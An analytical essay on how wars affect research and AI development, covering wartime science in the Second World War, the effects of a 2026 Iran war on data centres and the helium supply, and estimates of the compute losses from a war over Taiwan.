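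These counts are a poor guide to how much research people did. *Chemical Abstracts* could summarise only the journals that reached its editors, and American physicists were publishing less because they were busy with secret work. In 1940 they agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that these papers were missing and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. In Germany the gap was due more to bombing and defeat.

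In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), the historian Derek de Solla Price plotted the running total of papers summarised in *Physics Abstracts* since 1900. Growth slowed in each war and then returned to about its earlier rate, but the total stayed some years behind its old path.

### The American research office

Before the Second World War, the American government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Universities relied on money from foundations and companies, and many professors feared that they would lose their freedom if they took public funding. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, helped persuade President Roosevelt to fund a committee for military research. A year later it became part of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

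*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) collects all 2,254 of OSRD's contracts and traces what happened afterwards in the places it funded. OSRD committed over $9 billion in 2022 dollars to 461 companies and universities. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

In the First World War, the US government disrupted universities and companies by drawing scientists out of their laboratories. In the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) mostly contracted research out to universities and companies. When a problem was too complex to divide up, OSRD gathered people in a central laboratory at a university, such as the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar. OSRD chose projects that could help win the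 war, so it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which seemed more likely to matter in a later war.

The subjects of research changed a great deal. Radar accounted for 6.6% of the patents from OSRD's work, compared with 0.2% of American patents from 1933 to 1940. The figures for nuclear energy were 4% and 0.1%. MIT claimed in 1946 that five years of work on radar had advanced the field by 25 years. MIT was not a neutral judge, but radar did improve very quickly.

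Some research also moved abroad. Wartime radar depended on a much more powerful version of the magnetron, which British physicists built in early 1940. That September a British mission took one to the United States, because Britain couldn't develop and manufacture it fast enough while under attack. The Radiation Laboratory opened there within weeks.

### What the money did by 1970

Gross and Sampat tested whether wartime research had lasting effects. They grouped American patents by county and type of technology, so that electronics in one county counted as one cluster. They compared clusters where OSRD had paid for a large share of the patents in the 1940s with clusters where it had paid for a small share. The two groups had grown at about the same pace before 1940 but diverged after the war. A cluster with twice the OSRD share produced about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970.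 By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

The extreme case is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell after it ended, and by 1965 were more than ten times the pre-war level.

Gross and Sampat conclude that the growth lasted because the wartime work had gathered enough skilled people and firms in one place to attract others. Patents that cited OSRD's inventions explain almost none of the lasting growth, and the same is true of its contractors' later patents, so the wartime inventions themselves were not the main cause. The effect was also about as large in clusters that received little government money after the war, which counts against Cold War military funding as the explanation. The growth only happened in the 5% of counties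 that had produced the most patents in the 1930s, so the wartime money strengthened existing centres rather than creating new ones.

Some of the growth may have moved from elsewhere in the country. Patenting fell after the war in the clusters that OSRD had funded only lightly, and Gross and Sampat say their method can't distinguish new invention from invention that moved between places.

In the technologies that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded most, patenting grew over 50% more in the United States after the war than in Britain and France. A general post-war slump in those two countries can't explain the gap, because the comparison measures these technologies against others within each country. The gap could still overstate OSRD's effect if the war did special damage to British and French electronics, or if their engineers moved to America. Radar and nuclear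 physics were also advancing fast in several countries by 1939, so some of the American growth would probably have come anyway.

### Did mobilisation slow American productivity?

The economist Alexander Field has long argued that the Second World War did much less for American technology than most people think. Rockoff writes in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* that Field is attacking the belief in wartime "production miracles". American factories built enormous numbers of ships and aircraft, but Field asks whether they became more efficient and whether anything they learned was still useful after the war.

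Field's main measure is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, it grew by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941 and then fell by 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948, according to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025). If the earlier growth had continued, productivity in 1948 would have been about 36% higher than it was, a gap equal to ten years of growth at the old rate. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) puts the wartime fall, from 1941 to 1945, at 5.1% a year.

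Wartime factories had to switch abruptly to products they had never made. Shortages of materials then interrupted production, and managers hoarded whatever they could get. Workers became much faster at building a given aircraft, but most of what they learned applied only to that aircraft, and orders stopped when the war ended.

In *The Impact of World War II*, Field (2017) responds to the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that the mobilisation of 1942 to 1945 laid the foundations for America's rapid post-war growth. Gordon still holds this view, which was the conventional one for decades. The falling cost of building each type of ship and aircraft seems to support it.

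Part of the disagreement is about measurement. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was also three times as good, factories lost no productivity by switching to it, but if it was only twice as good, a third of its price was inflation and productivity had fallen. Nobody can settle this from market prices, because only the government bought bombers. Field therefore relies most on comparing 1941 with 1948, because factories were mainly making civilian goods in both years. Barely 5% of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had occurred by December 1941.

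His figure also depends on how much capital industry was using. Field includes the factories that the government built and estimates that manufacturing capital grew by 6.75% a year from 1941 to 1948. If much of that capital stood idle in 1948, his figure understates productivity growth. But capital has a weight of only 0.3 in his calculation, so its growth lowers productivity growth by about two percentage points a year. Even assuming no growth in capital, productivity would have risen by only 0.6% a year, far below the rate before the war. Field thinks his estimate of capital is, if anything, too low.

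Field's alternative history is harder to defend, because it assumes that manufacturing would otherwise have kept up its unusually fast progress of the 1930s, and nobody can test that. Even at half that rate, productivity in 1948 would have been over 20% higher than it was. The slowdown looks real, though the loss may be smaller than ten years of growth.

Other economists have proposed benefits that productivity figures would miss. Hugh Rockoff suggests that the war made Americans more confident that their country could solve big problems. Field replies that such confidence is hard to evaluate and may also have helped lead the country into the Vietnam War. David Mitch points out that military spending was permanently higher after the war. Field calls this a political consequence, but it was also important for science because military agencies paid for much of the research that followed.

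Field's findings are compatible with those of Gross and Sampat. He measures the efficiency of all manufacturing in 1948, while they count inventions, mainly in electronics, up to 1970. Much of the patent growth they found came after 1948. A country can make its factories less efficient for several years while paying for research that later leads to new industries.

### The net effect by country

The United States gained most. Its scientists put off much of their ordinary research for about five years, and its factories lost ground, but by the 1960s it had a large lead in electronics. Its position was also strong relative to countries that the war had ruined. A passage from Field's 2022 book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), describes a world in 1948 in which Japan was prostrate, Germany and much of Europe were wrecked, the Soviet Union had lost 20 million people, and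 Britain had been forced to sell much of what it owned overseas.

Germany lost the most as a scientific power, partly because the Nazis had dismissed many of its best scientists before the war began. A study comparing those dismissals with the bombing of university buildings found that losing people did more lasting harm. After 1945 the United States recruited about 1,600 German specialists, and the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 in one operation in October 1946. Occupying armies could also stop research in a field completely. In November 1945 American soldiers destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, the machines its physicists used to study the atomic nucleus.

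Britain came out of the Second World War with strong research in radar, computing and jet engines but too little money to exploit all of it. The Soviet Union suffered far worse destruction but still tested an atomic bomb in 1949, because its government gave the project whatever it needed. The overall damage to a country is therefore a poor predictor of what happens to the field its rulers care about most.

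For the world as a whole, the Second World War probably delayed most academic science by a few years and brought radar, nuclear technology and electronic computing forward, though no one knows by how much. The American army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the paths of artillery shells, but the engineers finished it only after the war. Someone would have built such a machine anyway, but perhaps not for several more years.

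### Which of these conditions hold for AI

AI is more like radar in 1940 than biochemistry in 1914. Armies want it, so a government at war would be unlikely to neglect it. Most frontier AI work also takes place in the United States, so the leading American companies are more like the American biologists, who lost little when the journals stopped coming. Researchers elsewhere who build on American work would be more like the biochemists.

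AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so closing borders would cut off less research than it did in 1914. Their ideas often spread when employees change jobs. A wartime government that tied researchers to one employer, or forbade them to discuss their work, could do more damage than one that only blocked foreign papers. Evidence from the First World War suggests that missing the few best ideas would do the most harm, and the transformer is an example of how much one idea can matter.

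The concentration of AI in a few companies would make it easier to redirect. OSRD had to bring in 461 contractors, while a government in 2026 could reach most frontier researchers through about five companies. That government would probably favour uses that could help within a year or two over slower work towards AGI, as OSRD favoured projects that could help win the war. But fear of being second can override that preference. The United States pursued the atomic bomb, a very uncertain project in 1940, largely because Germany might build one first.

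The largest difference between wartime science and AI today is money. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) transformed American research because the government had spent so little on it before. OSRD's whole budget, in 2022 dollars, would cover little more than three days of the capital spending on AI expected for 2026. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, enough to cover about eleven days. No government could multiply AI funding the way OSRD multiplied funding for physics, but a government could still reassign chips from other users.

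American scientists in the 1940s worked where no enemy could bomb them, with equipment their own country could make, whereas frontier AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan.

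## What did the 2026 war with Iran do to AI development?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and nine months later there is still no settlement. Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres, and the fighting cut off about a third of the world's helium, a gas that chip factories need. Neither loss has visibly slowed frontier AI. The war has probably affected where companies build data centres more than how fast AI improves, though some effects would not show up before 2027.

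### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The first strike on an Amazon data centre came on 1 March 2026, though some accounts give 28 February, the day the war began. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the status page of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, which recorded objects hitting a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in Dubai). A second UAE site failed the same day. In Bahrain, the first alert came at 05:56 UTC on 2 March, according to the copy of AWS's messages in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). It was still 1 March in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters, which may be why some reports give that date for all three sites.

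AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep running if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists several large banks, two payment firms and a delivery app among the customers with outages. It cites the Uptime Institute as calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size.

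Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centres support enemy military work. The claim has some basis. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that several news organisations had reported the American military was using Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. But an Air Force contractor told reporters that classified work stays in data centres on American soil, and nobody has shown that the strikes interrupted any of that work.

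Repairs went badly. On 30 April, AWS said that neither its UAE nor its Bahrain region could support customers' applications (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). On 15 September, it gave up on recovering data stored only in one of the UAE zones. By then, damage to several zones had taken the whole Bahrain region effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

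The loss to AI was still small. The Gulf sites seem to have run mostly ordinary business software. Most customers moved to other regions, and AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter. Even Amazon's huge Indiana campus, which does run AI, held only about 3% of the world's working AI chips.

### Helium

Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers and to keep the inside of their machines clean. The president of Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, told CBS News in *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* that 40 to 50% of his machines use helium and the factory would have to shut down without it. Other gases could replace helium for some uses, but the physicist Moses Chan estimates in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might cost 10,000 times more.

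Qatar makes its helium as a by-product of natural gas and ships it out through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Iran declared the strait closed to hostile shipping on the first day of the war. Commercial ship crossings fell from about 85 a day to 20 on 1 March and 4 on 2 March, according to hormuz.now's *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026). Later in March, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the gas complex where Qatar produces the helium. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports a Qatari estimate that restoring full operation would take at least three years.

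Taiwan was vulnerable to a disruption of Qatar's helium exports. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the customs category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea, which makes most of the world's memory chips, reportedly had enough helium to last until June. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*, written in the war's first weeks, warned that chip production could suffer once these stocks ran out.

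June passed without that happening. According to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026), chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions to production as of the end of July. The United States had already replaced Qatar as their leading helium supplier. In November the chemistry professor Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had heard of no chip plants shutting down. Her impression is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's quarterly sales had doubled in a year by then, which would have been very unlikely if Taiwan's fabs had been idle.

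Chipmakers got through the helium shortage mainly because they need only a small part of the world's supply and can pay almost anything for it. CBS News puts their share of consumption at one fifth. The table sets pre-war supply at 100 and assumes that chipmakers still need 20 and that no other producer increases output. Its figure for Wyoming's share of world supply, 20%, comes from Marketplace. Asian chipmakers have traditionally approved two sources, and the last column shows which would remain.

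| | Helium left | Share chipmakers need | Approved sources left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 100 | 20% | Qatar, Exxon (Wyoming) |
| Without Qatar | 67 | 30% | Exxon |
| Without Qatar and Wyoming | 47 | 43% | None |

Helium spot prices tripled and American exports rose by 70%. Fabs can easily absorb the higher price because helium is a small part of a chip's cost, but universities can't. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory only half the helium it had used the year before, and the lab's scientists had to consider which magnets to give up. At least one chipmaker, Polar, also faced rationing from one of its three suppliers.

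### Bromine, gas and electricity

Transformer also warned about bromine, which chipmakers use to etch circuits. The risk was probably smaller than for helium, because most of the world's bromine comes from the Dead Sea, and Israel and Jordan can export it through the Mediterranean and the Red Sea without going near Hormuz. Those routes also have risks in this war, but a bromine shortage bad enough to close a large fab would probably have been reported.

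Natural gas was a more serious worry. Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from imported gas, and before the war about a third of that gas came from Qatar. Taiwan's tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. South Korea was less exposed because it has large coal and nuclear plants. Taiwan must have found other cargoes or burned other fuels, since a long power cut at TSMC would have noticeably reduced Nvidia's sales. Replacing the Qatari gas probably made Taiwanese chips somewhat more expensive to produce, but strong demand was also pushing up chip prices, so the two effects are hard to separate.

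Energy prices mattered less to AI developers themselves. Oil was still roughly 40% above its pre-war price in mid-November, according to International Business Times' *US Strikes Iran's Qeshm Island as Tehran Claims More Tanker Mine Hits*. But Transformer cites an estimate that energy makes up 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a model, so doubling energy prices would raise that cost by no more than 6%. Most frontier data centres are also in the United States, which produces its own gas.

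### The memory shortage came first

Demand from AI companies was already pushing up memory prices before the war began. In early January, eight weeks before the first strike, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in a single quarter. AI companies were buying so much high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers had moved production to it. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the supply for laptops and phones shrank.

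The war could have worsened the memory shortage by stopping factories in South Korea. SK Hynix, one of the largest memory manufacturers, said there was almost no chance of that because it had several helium suppliers and enough in stock. The company had reason to reassure its customers, but Wang's finding in July supports its claim. So the war probably added little to the shortage. But the shortage made the war more dangerous for AI, because factories already at full capacity can't make up for lost production later.

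### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf's plans are much larger than anything Iran has hit. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together intend to build 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). In early 2026, all the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site involving OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle.

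Soliman argues that these plans will survive, because the Gulf still has cheap energy, patient state investors and a good position for serving South Asia and East Africa. He points out that Taiwan built its chip industry under decades of threats from China. The investment firm Brookfield has confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar will go ahead. But Soliman also reports that some American cloud companies were waiting to see how the war went, and he expected them to speed up again once they had more certainty. He was writing in May, during a ceasefire that collapsed in July.

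His case for defending the sites is weaker. By 6 May Iran had launched about 7,400 missiles and drones, and defences had stopped roughly 95% of them. Soliman concludes that protecting data centres is "eminently feasible". But around 400 got through, and direct hits on two buildings were enough to disable two of AWS's three zones in the UAE. Destroying some of the cooling units can also take a data centre offline, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the *Financial Times*. By September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the UAE was considering putting data centres underground, which would add to their cost.

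If cloud companies do stay away, a company that cancels a building in Abu Dhabi will probably install the chips somewhere else, because chips are scarce. AI development as a whole would slow down only if other places couldn't provide the electricity in time, which is a real possibility because new grid connections are slow.

### Money

In the spring the financial warnings looked at least as serious as the physical ones. Transformer expected expensive oil to cause inflation, which would push up interest rates and make it harder for AI companies to borrow. Technology shares were falling. Three Gulf states were reviewing how they invest their sovereign wealth funds, which have probably put billions of dollars into American AI companies. But Saudi Arabia and the UAE said their long-term plans had not changed.

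Cyprus Mail's *Oman, Iran discuss safeguarding maritime corridors, as attacks in Hormuz increase* (2026) says the closed strait caused a global economic crisis, but AI companies kept raising money. Amazon increased its planned capital spending for 2026 to $220 billion after the war had begun, and Anthropic found buyers for its huge share sale in November. The money may have cost these companies more than it would have in peacetime, and Gulf funds may have contributed less of it. But investors elsewhere were clearly willing to fund AI, at least in a crisis that had not become a depression.

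### New models, and what they can't tell us yet

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still releasing flagship models in November, so the war did not halt frontier AI. But these releases are poor evidence about the chip supply. An advanced chip takes three months or more to make, and developers then have to install it and train a model on it. Models released in November may have been trained on very few chips that fabs started making after the war began.

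Nvidia's sales are a better guide, but they might not show a modest loss. They grew by 103%. If the war cut them by 5%, they would have grown by 114% without it, and an outsider could not tell whether this had happened. Such a loss wouldn't matter much anyway. If the world's stock of AI chips would normally triple in a year, losing 5% of that year's new chips would delay its growth by about eleven days.

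### What would fail in a longer or wider war

At the start of December the Strait of Hormuz remains mostly closed. It partly reopened after an interim accord in June, but fighting soon resumed. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports that attackers hit 17 tankers in the strait in November, and that the traffic visible to ship trackers was about 6% of normal. The real figure is probably higher, because ships can turn off their transponders. The American military says it has escorted more than 4,000 commercial vessels through in recent months, while still blockading Iranian ports. Talks have stalled. Iran wants the blockade and oil sanctions lifted before it discusses reopening, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tankers struck in Hormuz as Iran hold talks with Qatar*.

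Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait reopened. His prediction fits the three-year repair estimate for Ras Laffan only if most of the helium equipment there survived. The operator has not said whether it did.

In a longer war, helium stockpiles would run out first. Suppliers are already drawing on helium stored in underground salt caverns, and the American government sold its reserve in 2024. Liquid helium also boils away in shipping containers, so nobody can keep a large amount in them for years.

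American helium offers better protection against a shortage, but most of it comes from one facility in Wyoming, and new American wells are years from producing much. An accident at the facility would leave Asian chipmakers without either of their traditional suppliers. They could still outbid hospitals and laboratories for the remaining helium, but they would first have to test and approve gas from new sources.

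Governments could also ban helium exports, leaving chipmakers unable to buy it at any price. Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that China temporarily banned exports this year, which disrupted supplies further. The United States might do the same if its own needs grew. The Pentagon has asked some contractors to quadruple their capacity to make certain weapons, which also take helium to produce. American helium has to cross the Pacific to reach Asian fabs, so it would be of little use to Taiwan under a blockade.

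## How much computing power would a war over Taiwan remove?

The war with Iran cut off some supplies that Taiwan's chip factories use, but the factories kept running. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan itself could stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips. Developers would keep the chips they already had, so AI development would slow but not stop. After 20 months without new chips, the world would have about a sixth of the AI compute it would otherwise have had, and AI would probably reach its milestones about a year late. If the war destroyed the factories, the delay could be two or three years.

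### What Taiwan makes

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips (the kind that calculate, as opposed to memory), based on factory capacity in 2024. *Silicon Triangle* (Schell, Diamond and Ellis) puts the share above 90%, but it uses older data and probably a narrower definition of "advanced". The higher figure is the better guide for AI, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC for their main AI processors.

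TSMC now makes some of these chips in Arizona. Its first fab there has produced 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, with about the same share of working chips as in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion to $265 billion. Plans already under way cover six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, and in July 2026 the company said it intended to build more. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips (smaller numbers mean newer generations) once the announced fabs are complete. But only parts of the site are likely to be running before 2029, according to New Electronics.

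Even TSMC's first Arizona fab could matter a great deal, because AI processors take up little of the company's total capacity. TSMC originally planned that fab for 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer yields 50 working chips of the largest size, the fab could make 12 million chips a year. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use two chips each, so that is enough for 6 million of them. A Blackwell does the work of a little over two H100s, so the fab could in principle supply about 14 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with the roughly 13 million that the whole world added in 2025. The American government would first have to displace Apple and the fab's other customers. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) reports that these customers have already booked four American fabs in full.

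Packaging is the bigger obstacle. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that TSMC has to send its Arizona chips back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Nvidia's processors need CoWoS packaging, which puts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona will use a different process, according to New Electronics, and TSMC planned to start building it only in the third quarter of 2026.

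Taiwan's packaging capacity is also growing quickly. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts CoWoS growth at 80% a year through 2027 and forecasts that one Taiwanese plant alone will pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. Silicon Wire's *TSMC's $56 Billion Year*, a less reliable source, puts TSMC's target for all its plants at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. If both figures are right, that one plant would have about a third of TSMC's packaging capacity.

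Samsung and Intel own most of the advanced capacity outside Taiwan, but they couldn't easily take over TSMC's orders. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* notes that one manufacturer's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's, and according to Stratechery, getting a chip to work on a new manufacturing process takes years. Intel was several generations behind TSMC in early 2024, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*. Intel has since started using a much newer process in Arizona, mainly for its own products.

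Samsung's main fabs are in South Korea, close to the likely fighting. South Korean factories also make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. A war that closed South Korea's ports could therefore delay the production of AI processors even if every TSMC fab survived.

Chinese companies make far fewer AI chips. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, reportedly planned to produce about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, each somewhat weaker than an H100. If the world's stock triples again this year, those chips would be little more than 1% of the increase.

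Taiwan's engineers are even harder to replace than its machines. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, say TSMC has about 73,000 staff and argue that much of what these workers know is hard to write down or teach. Without constant attention, the lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, might not run properly for even a day.

### Blockade, short war, destruction

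China could blockade Taiwan without firing on it. Bloomberg Economics assumes a full blockade would last a year, though it thinks the blockade would probably end much sooner. Chip inventories around the world would run out within weeks. The supply of chips would fall by 60%, and so would output of smartphones and other advanced electronics. The supply of AI chips would fall further, because so little of their packaging happens outside Taiwan.

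The fabs might not run for long under a full blockade. Taiwan's small stocks of natural gas would soon run down, and Wccftech reported that TSMC alone used more than 10% of the island's electricity. The government could keep the fabs running longer by burning coal and cutting off other users, but Taiwan also imports its coal and many of the chemicals the fabs need. A looser blockade would do much less harm. Bloomberg Economics describes one in which Chinese ships inspect and stop only some of the traffic. China might let chips through if it wanted to avoid a wider war.

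An invasion would probably stop the fabs at once. Bloomberg Economics expects cyberattacks, cut undersea cables, power failures and engineers unwilling to work under fire. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as saying an invasion would leave TSMC's plants "not operable". Bloomberg Economics thinks the fighting might last a few months but again models a full year.

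If the fabs survived, restarting them could take from weeks to a year. Samsung's Texas fab needed over a month to recover from a power cut in 2021. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) says it can take up to a year to test newly installed machines and bring a plant to full output. Making an advanced chip would then take another three months or more. A three-month war could therefore remove about seven months of output if the restart went well, and well over a year if it went badly.

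Destroyed fabs would take much longer to replace. Yadav and Reason cite a 2022 estimate that TSMC owned half the lithography machines made by ASML, the Dutch company that is the only supplier of the most advanced type. ASML has delivered a little over 300 of those advanced machines and makes about 50 a year. If TSMC still owns half, replacing them would take all of ASML's production for about three years. Making AI chips wouldn't require all the new machines, but phone makers, carmakers and armies would want chips from them too.

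A single missile would probably not stop production of TSMC's newest chips, which is starting in five fab phases at once. Borecraft notes that an earthquake at one site would no longer stop the whole generation. According to Tom's Hardware, a researcher at the body that runs Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major fabs, told reporters that one missile there could halt iPhone production for several years, which seems exaggerated. But a long bombardment could hit all the sites, and Bloomberg Economics warns that many military targets are close to industrial areas.

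Taiwan might also disable the fabs itself. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow them up, because the threat probably wouldn't deter China and losing the fabs would hurt Taiwan for decades if it won the war. They think sabotage, such as contaminating the mirrors inside lithography machines, is more credible, and note that engineers might do this without orders.

### Twenty months or fifteen years

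*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online post, cites two estimates of how long a recovery would take. In one, other companies take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world production of microprocessors falls to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The post doesn't explain the calculation behind either estimate.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A rival could catch up with TSMC by making equally good chips in a single fab, while the world was still short of millions of chips. According to TrendForce, fabs outside Taiwan used to take about 18 months to build, and testing and expanding production can take another year. So the 20-month estimate is plausible only if rivals already have most of the fabs needed to replace the lost ones.

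The 15-year estimate, which dates from 2022, assumes that the world would lose Taiwan's engineers and its many suppliers of materials and parts as well as its fabs, and that replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars. Without the engineers, even a finished fab might make few working chips for years.

But losing every fab in Taiwan would still leave 38% of the world's advanced logic capacity, which can produce vastly more computing power than the factories of the early 2000s did. Output could fall to early-2000s levels only if losing Taiwanese parts and materials also shut nearly every fab elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics tries to allow for such losses in its war scenario, along with export bans and disrupted shipping, and estimates that advanced output outside China would fall by 75% instead of 62%. That would idle about a third of the surviving capacity, which is serious but far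 from a return to the early 2000s. One reader of the post also pointed out that the 15-year estimate predates TSMC's production in Arizona.

For AI chips, the time needed to rebuild packaging is probably a better guide than either estimate. TSMC bought an old display factory in Taiwan in August 2024 and expects it to package more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. That conversion would take a little over two years, with experienced staff and suppliers nearby. A similar plant in America could package roughly everything the first Arizona fab could make. So if the world lost Taiwan completely, it might return to its 2025 rate of AI chip production in two to three years, provided South Korea could still supply memory. Demand would have grown far beyond that rate by then.

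### Working through a 20-month stop

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world's installed compute normally grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and supply stops for 20 months. The stock would otherwise have grown by a factor of 2.5^(20/12), or about 4.6, so it ends at about 22% of its trend level.

Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Effective compute, which is the stock multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then normally grows by a factor of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 a year. Without new chips, it grows by a factor of only three a year, which on a logarithmic scale is ln 3 / ln 7.5, or about 55% of the normal pace. In 20 months, researchers would make as much progress as they normally make in 11, a delay of nine months.

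The loss would be larger on Epoch AI's estimates. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a 20-month stop in the supply of new chips would leave the stock 6.2 times smaller than the trend implies, or 7.3 times smaller if 9% of the old chips failed each year. Ignoring chip failures, progress would continue at half its former pace during the stop, a delay of ten months. An individual company could fall further behind its own trend. For example, OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the same stop would leave it with about a tenth of the compute its trend implies.

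After the last shipment, the shortage would take up to three months to affect developers, because they would still be installing chips they had already received.

The least certain input is how fast methods would improve. Researchers have improved them threefold a year, but while their chip supply was growing very fast. If improvement almost stopped without new chips, as the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest it might, the delay would be close to the full 20 months.

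A middle assumption is that new ideas get harder to find, so researchers need ever more compute to keep up the same pace. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency might then rise by the same amount each year instead of tripling. If it started at 100 and kept rising at its initial rate of about 110 a year, it would reach 283 after 20 months, compared with 624 on the old trend. The total delay would be about 14 months. AI systems that do research could shorten this, but running them would leave fewer chips for experiments.

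Some supply would probably continue. The table starts with a chip stock of 100 that normally triples each year, so it is growing at about 110 a year when the war begins. Factories outside Taiwan then supply a constant share of that rate for 20 months. The last column assumes that methods improve only as fast as the chip stock grows.

| Share of supply that continues | Stock after 20 months | Delay if methods still improve threefold a year | Delay if methods depend on new chips |
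|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 10% | 118 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 25% | 146 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 40% | 173 | 7 months | 14 months |
| No war | 624 | | |

The 25% row matches Bloomberg Economics' war scenario for all advanced electronics, and the 40% row matches its blockade scenario. For AI chips, 10% or less is more realistic until there are enough packaging plants outside Taiwan. Even 40% of the old supply would prevent less than a third of the delay, because AI compute has been growing so fast that adding chips at a steady rate would leave it far below the earlier trend.

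If the war destroyed the fabs, the shortage might last three or four years. Under the middle assumption about methods, three years without new chips would delay AI by a little over two years, and four years by a little over three. Production in Arizona would shorten both delays somewhat.

### Would the United States or China lose more?

The United States would lose more chips than China would, because American companies buy most of them. The effect on the US lead over China is harder to predict.

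*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China's own chip production would be hard to stop without bombing, while American companies would lose their main supplier immediately. Bloomberg Economics' war scenario seems to support this, with China short of 30% of its chips while output of advanced electronics elsewhere falls by 75%. But the figure for China is weak evidence about AI processors, because it covers chips of every kind, including the older types that China makes in huge numbers.

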